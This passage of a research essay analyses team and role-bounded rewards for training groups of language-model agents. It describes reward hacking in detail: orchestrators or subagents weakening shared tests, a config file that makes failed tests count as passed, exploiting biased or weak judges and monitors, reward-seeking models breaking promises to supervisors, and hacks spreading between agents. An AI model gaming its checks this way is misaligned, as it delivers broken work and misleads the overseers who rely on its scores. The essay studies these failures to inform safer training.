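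That preference has to cover more than the answer to the assigned question. Suppose an extractor has to find a company's revenue and finds that the company later corrected the figure. Karabiyik's local reward for short answers was *token-F1*, which combines the share of the agent's words that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the agent included. If the reference has four words and the extractor gives only those four, it scores 1. If it adds an eight-word warning about the correction, only a third of its words match, and its score falls to 0.5. Training on that reward would teach the extractor to leave out the correction, which is the information the synthesizer needs most.

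A developer could write a better grader, but would need one for every role. Karabiyik needed one measure for numbers, another for short passages and a third for free-form reasoning, plus a larger model to supply the reference answers. Zhao and colleagues needed a known correct solution to score their tester. A joint reward avoids most of this work. Liu and colleagues list this as an advantage of MAGRPO, which lets agents specialise as the task requires without complicated reward design.

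The extra work grows with the orchestrator's freedom to define roles. A fixed team of five has five roles to grade, but an orchestrator like K2.5's, which invents a new role whenever it creates a subagent, would need a grader that can judge subtasks no developer has seen. That grader would probably be another language model, which costs money to run on every subtask and makes mistakes.

### Noise and coasting under a team reward

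Team rewards can also slow learning, and the effect grows with the size of the team. Suppose the team's score is the average of n subtask scores, each of which varies independently by a typical amount σ, and one subagent finds an improvement worth δ on its own subtask. Under a local reward, the improvement raises the reward by δ against noise of σ. Under the team reward, the increase shrinks to δ/n while the noise shrinks only to σ/√n, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise by a factor of √n. The number of attempts needed to detect the improvement grows with the square of that factor, so training needs about n times as many attempts, or roughly 20 times as many for a team of 20 subagents.

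This problem probably explains part of the result in StarCraft, and OpenAI avoided it by starting with low team spirit. Real tasks can be better or worse than the formula suggests. If one subagent's mistake ruins the whole project, the team's score carries a strong signal about that mistake.

The second problem with a shared reward is that one agent can coast on the other's work. Liu and colleagues found that their main agent often wrote a backup in case the helper's function failed. In one example, the helper's code could crash when it compared a number with a piece of text, and the main function caught the error and solved the problem itself. The pair earned the same reward as it would have with a working helper. The backup made the program more reliable, but on every problem where it worked, training put no pressure on the helper to improve.

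Shared rewards may also make agents too similar. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* cites earlier work on Neural MMO, a game with hundreds of agents, in which team rewards produced uniform strategies where a mix of roles would have been more useful. In the paper's own StarCraft battles, units with individual rewards behaved somewhat less alike than units with shared rewards, but the gap was small compared with the variation between runs.

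Developers can reduce the noise without giving up the team reward. AT-GRPO's four responses all start from the same position, so earlier events don't affect the differences between their scores. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how the shared result would have changed if one agent had acted differently while the others did the same. It uses that difference as the agent's credit, so a helper that contributed nothing would get no credit.

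These methods weaken the performance argument for local rewards but not the safety argument. As with E3-Orch, more precise credit also helps training find a successful cheat. If a subagent weakens a shared test and the team's score goes up, COMA gives that subagent the credit. An engineer who uses local rewards only to get a cleaner signal may well drop them once better credit assignment is available.

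### The commercial case for training teams

Companies now have strong reasons to train teams, whatever reward they use. In April 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Agents* to improve agents mainly through the software around them, with some fine-tuning. Experience with large-scale reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems was a bonus. By October, the company was advertising the post as *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, with both kinds of experience among the main qualifications and a salary of $500,000 to $850,000. One sample project is to build reinforcement learning environments that "train groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently".

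The listing describes large groups of agents as a new way to get better results by using more computing power on a problem. It also asks for an appreciation of incentives and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Anthropic evidently sees the division of rewards as a problem, but the listing doesn't say how the company plans to solve it. The listing makes it seem more likely that Anthropic trains agents to work in teams, as the Cooperative AI Foundation guessed. As recently as May, Zhang could find no public statement from Anthropic or OpenAI on whether they used reinforcement learning to teach the agents in their coding products to coordinate.

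OpenAI has since used a very large team of agents on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. In September 2026, it published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system produced the proof, and the company released it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

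A result like that makes it harder to persuade people to accept any restriction on team training, but it isn't evidence that the agents needed a team reward. Frozen subagents, or subagents with purely local rewards, might have achieved it too. Formal mathematics is one of the easier places to use local rewards, because Lean can check a small intermediate result, or *lemma*, just as reliably as the final theorem. A developer wouldn't need a new grader for each of 10,000 agents.

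But Lean checks only whether a lemma is true. An agent rewarded for each lemma it proves could prove thousands of easy ones that nobody needs, and an agent that found the whole approach couldn't work would earn nothing for saying so unless that was its assignment. The orchestrator could compensate by choosing lemmas well and asking agents to report such problems. Rewarding agents for the finished theorem gives them some incentive to prove useful lemmas and report problems, without the developer having to design it. Developers may adopt team rewards more for this convenience than for any measured gain in performance.

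## One model in every role: whether the boundary survives shared weights

Even if a developer scores every subagent only on its own subtask, the orchestrator has to learn from the team's result, since nothing else measures whether it divided the work well. When one network plays every role, as in WideSeek-R1, training on that team reward also changes the weights the subagents use.

How much this matters depends on how much of each update comes from the orchestrator's role and how much of what the network learns in that role carries over to its work as a subagent.

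### How the team reward reaches the subagent

The training algorithm adds up a contribution from every instance's work. With one orchestrator and n subagents, the change to the weights θ is proportional to

w₀A₀∇log π(τ₀) + w₁A₁∇log π(τ₁) + … + wₙAₙ∇log π(τₙ)

Here τ₀ is the orchestrator's *trajectory*, the full sequence of its actions in one run, and τ₁ to τₙ are the subagents' trajectories. The probability that the network produces a trajectory is π(τ), and ∇log π(τ) is the direction in which to move the network's weights θ to make that trajectory more likely. A is the *advantage*, which measures how far the reward was above the average for similar attempts, and w is how heavily the algorithm counts that trajectory. Under the safety proposal, A₀ depends on the team's result R and each subagent's advantage depends only on its own score r, but all the terms update the same θ.

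After a small update of size η, the orchestrator's term has changed the log-probability of any action b that the network might take as a subagent by about

η · w₀A₀ · ∇log π(τ₀) · ∇log π(b)

The product of the two directions measures how closely they agree. If it is zero, what the network learned as orchestrator has no effect on b, and if it is positive, an orchestrator's success makes b more likely. So the boundary between the roles holds only if the directions that matter in one role are nearly unrelated to those that matter in the other.

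Suppose the orchestrator in the payments example sees a shared test fail while combining the patches, and it weakens the test. The team scores 1.0 instead of 0.5, so training reinforces the edit. In the next run, the same network, now acting as a subagent, opens the same code and sees a failing test. Its instructions are different, but most of the text it sees is the same, so the earlier training probably makes it somewhat more likely to weaken the test in this role too.

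The size of w₀ depends on choices developers usually make for other reasons. For example, the orchestrator might write 2,000 *tokens* (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) while each of eight subagents writes 6,000.

| What counts equally | Orchestrator's share of the weight | Eight subagents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 4% | 96% |
| Every trajectory | 11% | 89% |
| Every role | 50% | 50% |

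The team reward can therefore carry either 4% or 50% of the weight in the same run. In Moonshot's method, training ignores the subagents' steps, so the orchestrator's share is 100%. This matters once the new checkpoint takes over the subagents' role.

### What the roles learned in 36 training runs

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, measured how such shares work out in practice. They trained three kinds of team:

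- In the *evaluator team*, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- In the *voting team*, three voters answer separately and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In the *orchestrator team*, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Each team worked on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each combination of team, subject and model size once with one set of weights for all roles and once with a separate set for each type of role, for 36 conditions in total. They trained only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. In every condition, all roles received the same reward, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

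Zeng and colleagues measured performance, not safety. They did not look for cheating, collusion or agents that gave up their own scores. Their results are useful here because they show how one network divides its learning among several roles.

Training improved the team in all 36 conditions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

| Team and task | Untrained team | Trained team, separate weights | One trained model, one answer |
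|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, mathematics | 28.7 | 57.6 | 49.9 |
| Voting, mathematics | 31.2 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| Orchestrator, mathematics | 32.1 | 55.5 | 49.9 |
| Evaluator, programming | 12.0 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Voting, programming | 12.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Orchestrator, programming | 15.0 | 21.8 | 19.4 |

The last column shows a single model that the researchers trained alone and rewarded only for its own answers. Copies of that model in every role matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator teams. Only the evaluator team with separate weights did better than the copies, and much of its advantage came from extra room to write. Each mathematics response had a limit of 5,120 tokens, and the evaluator had learned to send back answers that ran out of space. A single model with a higher limit closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes. The copies' performance is mildly encouraging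 for role-bounded rewards, because they had never received a team reward. But the problems were short and involved no tools, and one model can do the whole job in that setting.

Teams with shared weights did worse. On mathematics with the largest model, all three teams scored 6 to 12 points lower than those with separate copies. The main reason seems to be how much each role implicitly counted in the update. The algorithm averaged each output's contribution over its own tokens, so each token in a short output counted for more. On mathematics, the roles that settle the final answer (the evaluator, aggregator and synthesizer) wrote much less than the roles that solve the problem. Their share of the update was well above their share of the outputs at every checkpoint the researchers examined, and the solving roles learned slowly. On programming, output lengths were more similar and the roles'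 shares of the update were nearly even.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues retrained one voting team with shared weights and counted longer outputs more heavily. This team learned almost as fast as the team with separate weights and reached about the same peak.

Every role in these runs had the same reward, so the shares changed how each role learned but not what training rewarded it for. The shares would matter for safety if a developer gave the workers local rewards and left the synthesizer on the team reward. The same averaging would then give the team reward more influence over the shared network than the number of synthesizer trajectories suggests. Zeng and colleagues note that WideSeek-R1 and another system, Recursive Agent Optimization, reweight their trajectories to keep the many subagents from dominating the update. This is sensible for performance, but it would also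 weaken a role-bounded reward.

Teams with separate weights learned faster than those with shared weights in nearly every matched pair and usually reached a higher peak, but on mathematics, the voting and orchestrator teams at the two larger sizes then got worse. The three voters or workers shared an adapter, which took three optimisation steps for every one that the other roles took, and its outputs became increasingly random. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline past the end of the run. Teamwork doesn't seem to cause the decline, since a lone generator also got worse. Sharing weights doesn't reliably prevent it. The shared-weight voting team that counted longer outputs more heavily also declined, and most of the other shared-weight runs stopped too soon after their peak to show whether they would decline.

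Zeng and colleagues also ran one voting team in which each voter's reward depended only on its own answer. These voters still ended up less accurate than the single trained model, but late in training the gap was wider under the team reward. This is only one run, though it agrees with the earlier comparisons in which local rewards did no harm. In a different run, which used a team reward, the workers in the smallest orchestrator team for programming learned to leave their code blocks unclosed, which made their own answers invalid. The synthesizer closed its own block, so the team's score didn't suffer and nothing corrected the workers.

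### Whether a role prompt can keep behaviours apart

One network can learn different behaviour for different roles. In the shared evaluator team with 1.7 billion parameters, the same weights wrote the answers and judged them. As evaluator, the network accepted only 28 of 714 wrong answers that had been cut off. A network could in principle learn in the same way to pursue the whole team's result when it acts as orchestrator and only its own assignment when it acts as subagent.

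Jan Betley's essay *RL creates split personas* (August 2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces this kind of split. On this view, a heavily trained model learns to adopt, in each context, whichever *persona* is most likely to earn reward there. The persona includes beliefs, such as whether the situation is a simulation, and tendencies, such as cheating. Betley offers this as a way of thinking about the evidence and reports no new experiments.

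Some experiments suggest that the boundary can survive shared weights. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) found that cheating a model learned through reinforcement learning stayed largely in the contexts where it had been rewarded, with limited spread beyond coding. The discussion of *RL creates split personas* quotes an account of a model that took harmful or deceptive actions when it expected them to raise its score, but appeared aligned when no reward or grading was in view. That model also didn't hide its own cheating when its job was to monitor for reward hacking, which is the closest of these results to a change of role within a team.

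The separation can only be as good as the network's ability to recognise its role. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, that, in general, motivations carry over more between settings that are more alike. Current models seem to confine some score-seeking to automatically graded work, but only because they can tell when an automatic grader is judging them. Orchestrators and subagents often share the same code, tools and user request, and may differ only in part of their instructions. If a subagent can launch its own subagents, a single instance has both roles at once.

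A context-dependent habit can also return unexpectedly. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes an experiment in which a model was trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. The model generally behaved well afterwards, but it became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even on unrelated subjects. Similarly, a subagent might keep to its role in every ordinary test, then start serving the whole team when its assignment reads like an orchestrator's brief.

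Keeping the roles perfectly apart would also defeat much of the purpose of sharing weights. Developers share them partly so that what the network learns in one role helps it in the others. A useful lesson, such as how to read an unfamiliar codebase, may transfer between roles through the same mechanism as a harmful one.

### Why a trait may spread anyway

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, expresses this worry mathematically in a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. A trait is any tendency whose frequency researchers can measure, such as weakening tests. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures instead of relying on intuition.

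*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In biology, the equation relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it goes together with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For small updates, the simplest version is

change in a trait's frequency ≈ η · Cov(trait, advantage)

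where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to score above average. The reward doesn't have to depend on the trait at all. In a toy experiment, the researchers rewarded a simple policy for a hidden quality of its actions and gave some actions a trait that correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no available action had the trait, training couldn't change its frequency.

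This formula shows what the shares in the earlier table do. Suppose a network ignores its role completely and weakens the shared test with the same probability p everywhere. With the scores from the patch example, it gains 0.5 by doing so as orchestrator and loses 0.1 as subagent. If the orchestrator's share of the weight is s, the covariance is

p(1 − p) · [0.5s − 0.1(1 − s)]

This is positive when s is more than 1/6, the same value of λ above which the shortcut increased the reward. A network that can't distinguish its roles is in effect trained on a mixed reward, with the orchestrator's share as the mixing weight, even if the developer has set λ to 0. Tampering becomes rarer if every token or every trajectory counts equally, but more common if every role does.

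Many training methods, including the one Zeng and colleagues used, also divide each advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If tampering were the only thing that varied, this would make the orchestrator's gain and the subagent's loss equally large and raise the threshold to 1/2. Real networks fall between ignoring their role and separating the roles perfectly, so a developer could not safely rely on either threshold.

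The local grader penalises a subagent for tampering, but only if the tampering occurs in training. If subagents almost never face a failing shared test there, the tendency to tamper that they pick up from the orchestrator's role may go uncorrected until after release.

Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If they are spread across 100 environments, each local trick gets about 100 updates, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 10,000. In an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start as a very rare way of reasoning and still dominate after training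 if the environments are varied enough.

For a team, the prediction depends on which behaviour is rewarded in every role. If all instances receive the team reward, acting for the final result is rewarded in every role, so varied team training should favour it. If subagents have role-bounded rewards, acting for the final result is rewarded only in the orchestrator role, but raising the present instance's own score is still rewarded in both. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that instances with this motive generally have no goal in common, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. A role-bounded reward might therefore make loyalty to the team less likely to spread, even on shared weights, but make ordinary reward-seeking more likely. The increase in reward-seeking is a real concern, since Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026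 that reinforcement learning can increase it over the course of training.

### What experiments on transfer have found

The best-known evidence that bad behaviour spreads is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which cheating on coding tasks led to sabotage elsewhere. The researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat, through invented documents or prompts. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so the correction spread less widely than the cheating had.

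If local rewards correct the subagent only on familiar subtasks, while what the shared network learns as orchestrator generalizes more widely, the boundary will look firmer in training than it is. But learning to cheat doesn't always seem to lead to wider misalignment. A team at AISI repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared in only some training runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues could also prevent much of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which is called *inoculation prompting*. This suggests that the orchestrator's instructions affect what the network carries over to other roles. If the network is openly told to put the whole result first when it acts as orchestrator, it may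 treat doing so as part of that job and not as a general rule. Puria warns that such prompts might instead strengthen the unwanted motive and tie it to some other feature of the training environment.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four controlled environments with loopholes, where they learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence or changing a score field that the designers had left exposed. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Some also grew more common while normal performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only the team's score would have missed them.

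Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training did not cover. If training rewards a subagent for honest reports, the same network may become more honest as orchestrator.

None of these experiments trained one network with a team reward as orchestrator and a local reward as subagent, then tested whether the subagent began to pursue the team reward. OpenAI thinks its agents' improvised communication grew out of training with the collaboration tool, which may be evidence of such an effect, but the company hasn't published which rewards it used. Testing this with small models would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same team with shared and with separate weights, vary the orchestrator's share, and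 count how often the subagents weaken a shared test.

A method from *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) could help with the measurement. Selvendran divided a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the search query and extracting the answer. Selvendran then assigned each role to either the trained or the untrained network and tested all 16 combinations. Training raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Training one network on one reward can therefore change its roles very unevenly. Using the same method to count tampering instead of correct answers would show whether the subagent's role had changed along with the orchestrator's.

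### What separate weights would buy

With separate weights, the subagent's update no longer includes the orchestrator's gradient term, so the team reward can't reach the subagent that way. This works only if the subagent's own reward is also role-bounded. Zeng and colleagues gave each role its own adapter, but in all 36 main runs they trained every adapter on the team's result.

Adapters make it fairly inexpensive to separate the roles. The large underlying model stays frozen, training changes only a small set of extra weights for each role, and one machine can hold all of them in memory. The added expense is very small for a developer who already planned to use adapters. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare adapters with training all of a model's weights, so it's less clear that adapters would be enough for the long reinforcement learning that leading companies use. Two complete models would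 cost more to train, test and run, and neither would benefit from the other's training, including any gains in honesty.

The larger limitation is that the two networks usually start as copies of the same pretrained and post-trained model, so both inherit any tendency it has to act for the group. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning strengthens tendencies that are common at the start. A local grader might reduce an inherited habit of tampering where it loses the subagent points, but it would not reduce harmless-looking favours to other instances. The developer therefore has to make the split before any training with a team reward. A company that already teaches its general model to work in teams would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat much of the later training for the subagent, which is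 probably the remedy's main drawback.

Even then, the networks' training data has to stay separate. In Evans's work on *subliminal learning*, which Qureshi also describes, a model taught to prefer owls wrote apparently meaningless number sequences, and a second model trained on them came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, as an orchestrator and a subagent copied from one model would. Training the subagent on the orchestrator's successful transcripts, or training the next general model on both networks' transcripts, could therefore pass on tendencies that nobody can see in the text. A subagent built from an unrelated base model should be much less exposed to this, but few developers have a second base model of similar quality.

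## When each subagent has its own grader to exploit

Separate networks can keep the team's reward away from a subagent, but under a role-bounded reward the subagent still learns from its local grader. Each local grader is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for useful work, and training favours whatever raises the proxy's score. At every mixing weight in the patch example, the reward favoured the shortcut that exploited the local grader.

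According to Zhang's survey, every added reward of this kind gives the model a new sub-problem to hack. Agents make redundant tool calls when a grader rewards successful ones, and write longer messages when it scores messages. If the grader is a model from the same family as the agent, the two can drift together during training until the grade means little. Zhang points out that when designers add such scores to the final result, only the final result is anchored in ground truth. A role-bounded reward removes that anchor from the subagent's training, so the local grader must itself be anchored in ground truth.

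### Dividing one weak grader's score

A 2026 Stanford course project, Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested whether how a team divides its reward affects how much it exploits a weak grader. Three agents, each an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its own adapter, discussed a programming problem in a supposedly private channel, and one submitted the code. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model, the monitor, read the conversation and the code, but not the tests, and gave a score from 0 to 1. Park ran the tests separately and kept the results out of training.

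The *over-reward gap* is the monitor's score minus the true pass rate. A gap of 0.25 means that the reward is too high by, on average, a quarter of the maximum reward.

Park compared three rules for assigning credit. Under shared credit, every agent received the monitor's score for the team. Under per-agent credit, the monitor also graded each agent's contribution. Under counterfactual credit, which used the COMA idea described earlier, Park resampled one agent's contribution to see how the monitor's score changed. Park expected counterfactual credit to track real progress, and per-agent grades to widen the gap by giving each agent its own proxy to exploit.

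The table shows the results on 50 problems from HumanEval+, a programming benchmark the agents had not trained on. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Rule | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared credit | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, per-agent credit | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
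| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

These results support only half of the hypothesis. Counterfactual credit did much better than the other two rules, but per-agent and shared credit tied with a gap of 0.25. The per-agent gap narrowed in the second half of training, from 0.31 to 0.25. Park still concludes that per-agent grades widen the gap, which is true only relative to counterfactual credit. The per-agent gap was also larger than the single agent's, but by only about one standard error.

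The monitor readily gave high scores to failing programs, which averaged 0.61, compared with 0.73 for passing ones. One failing program, which scored 0.8, was supposed to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, including overlaps. It used a standard Python function that skips overlaps, so it would find "aa" twice in "aaaa" instead of three times. In another case, the monitor praised the team's discussion and peer review of code that failed every test.

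This may explain why counterfactual credit worked. If the monitor gives a team discussion a high score for its general look, the score will probably stay high after Park replaces one agent's part, so most of the undeserved credit cancels out. But as with the weakened shared test, the rule would still credit an agent whose own contribution fooled the monitor.

The experiment is also a poor test of role-bounded rewards. All three agents worked on the same problem, and the monitor graded each of them after reading everyone's work. According to Park, each agent's grade multiplied an advantage calculated from the team's score. The team's score therefore still determined whether an action became more or less likely, and the agent's grade affected only the size of the change.

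This is a small project by one student, with one pair of models and one type of task. Another difference that looked clear halfway through training disappeared with more training and more runs. The results are modest evidence that giving each agent its own grade doesn't protect a weak grader from exploitation, and weaker evidence that it makes the problem worse.

### Learning what the grader wants

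A subagent can learn one narrow trick for exploiting its grader, such as always skipping a difficult test, or it can learn to seek reward in general. General reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a subagent whose goal is to do the job well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They used four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another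 copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it.

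The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three rose during training. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

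The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
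|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the grader rewarded dishonesty. A developer who tested it only with graders that reward honesty would think training had made it more honest.

Learning to cheat also seems to make models more sensitive to graders. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. So a subagent that learns to fool one local grader may also become more attentive to what other graders reward.

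Clear instructions may therefore not be enough for a subagent with a narrow grader. The orchestrator could ask the extractor in the earlier revenue example to report corrections, but a reward-seeking extractor would still have a reason to leave them out. In that case, improving the grader would help more than improving the instructions.

A team reward could produce the same habit, because the final result also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues did not compare broad graders with narrow ones, and their evidence on training comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks. But a narrow grader is designed to score only a small part of the project, so it leaves more useful work that a reward-seeking subagent has no reason to do.

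### Subtasks with answers that can be checked

One could reply that local hacks are an acceptable downside. Farquhar and colleagues' argument about single steps would also apply to short subtasks: a hack within one should be easier to detect and prevent. It should also do less damage than a hack spread over many instances.

There is good evidence for this where a program can check the result. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 task attempts that confirmed four hacks. All four came from repeated attempts at the same faulty task, so repairing that task would have removed them all. In *Gaia2* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark for agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers until the code overwhelmed the model judging them. The researchers added one check on the style of the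 answers, and the hack stopped.

An orchestrator may also reduce hacking by splitting one very hard task into several manageable ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with planted loopholes, and most of them hacked more often as the tasks got harder.

But a program can fail even when each of its parts passes its own checks. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the reward-hacking gap in coding grew with the size of the program. An agent could score well with features that were each correct locally, without building the structure that lets them work together. The same failure can occur when every subagent has a sound grader for its own feature, because no local grader checks how the features fit together. The orchestrator's reward would fall, but the subagents would get no signal about what to change.

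Models can pass even a check with a definite answer without doing the task as intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that were trained on reasoning problems and learned to satisfy the checking program while avoiding the reasoning it was supposed to test.

### Research, judgement and long tasks

The reply is much weaker for subtasks such as summarising the evidence on a treatment, where no program can check whether the answer is good. Developers usually have another model score the answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria.

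In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A developer who saw only the training judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

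The researchers reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points, but its scores on science questions still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak.

Cost makes this worse for local graders. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues could afford it only for occasional checks. For the same money, a developer with 20 subagents could pay for a weak grade of each subagent's work or, if the texts are about the same length, one strong grade of the finished report. A role-bounded reward requires a grade for each subagent, and the developer may not be able to afford good ones.

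Reward hacking can also take a long time to notice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one bias at a time, such as a bonus for self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A model trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on a medical benchmark, while the same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. In ordinary training nobody knows the bias in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that hacking often becomes visible only after the run has gone wrong.

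Reading the subagent's own record may not reveal the problem either. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's record and the reported outcome for 40 runs, and asked whether each run involved reward hacking. The model was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. To settle these cases, the researchers also used evidence such as the grader's code and records of how the score was produced. A developer has that evidence for its own local graders, but when a literature review is scored against a rubric, records of the scoring don't show whether the review is good.

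Long subtasks have both problems, because there is more to read and more room for hacks that take several steps. The argument that local hacks are easier to detect therefore depends on how the orchestrator divides the work. It doesn't hold for a subagent that spends a week investigating why a drug trial failed.

### Many small hacks and one joint hack

Suppose that each of 100 subagents cheats 5% of the time and a reviewer catches four out of five cheats. On average, one cheat per project gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One bad entry does little harm if the subagents are writing separate entries for a catalogue, but one bad part may be enough to break a payments program whose parts all have to work.

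This calculation treats the cheats as independent, but subagents are often copies of one model trained on the same graders. A flaw in one grader can lead all 100 to cheat in the same way. The total damage is then much larger, although the repeated pattern should be easier to spot and a single fix to the grader may stop the cheating.

Hacks can also spread between subagents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) taught small coding models how a test environment worked, then rewarded them for passing its flawed tests. One model learned to add a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed. The researchers then showed five of its submissions for different tasks to other models that had not had this training. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 74% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%,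 Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

A role-bounded reward would not discourage this, because an agent that copies a successful hack raises its own score. Whether a rare hack spreads from one agent to the next depends on

ℛ = kθ₁/u₀

where k is the number of earlier submissions an agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a hack, and u₀ is its success rate when none is. The hack becomes more common if ℛ is above 1 and rarer if it is below. With invented values of k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks has ℛ = 0.625, and the hack dies out. On harder tasks where it succeeds only 40% of the time, ℛ is 1.25 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to copy.

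The orchestrator can make this worse. Several of the orchestrators Hu and colleagues tested gave more work to the cheating coder than to a clean version of the same model. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the tests had passed, so they should probably not see the local grader's score.

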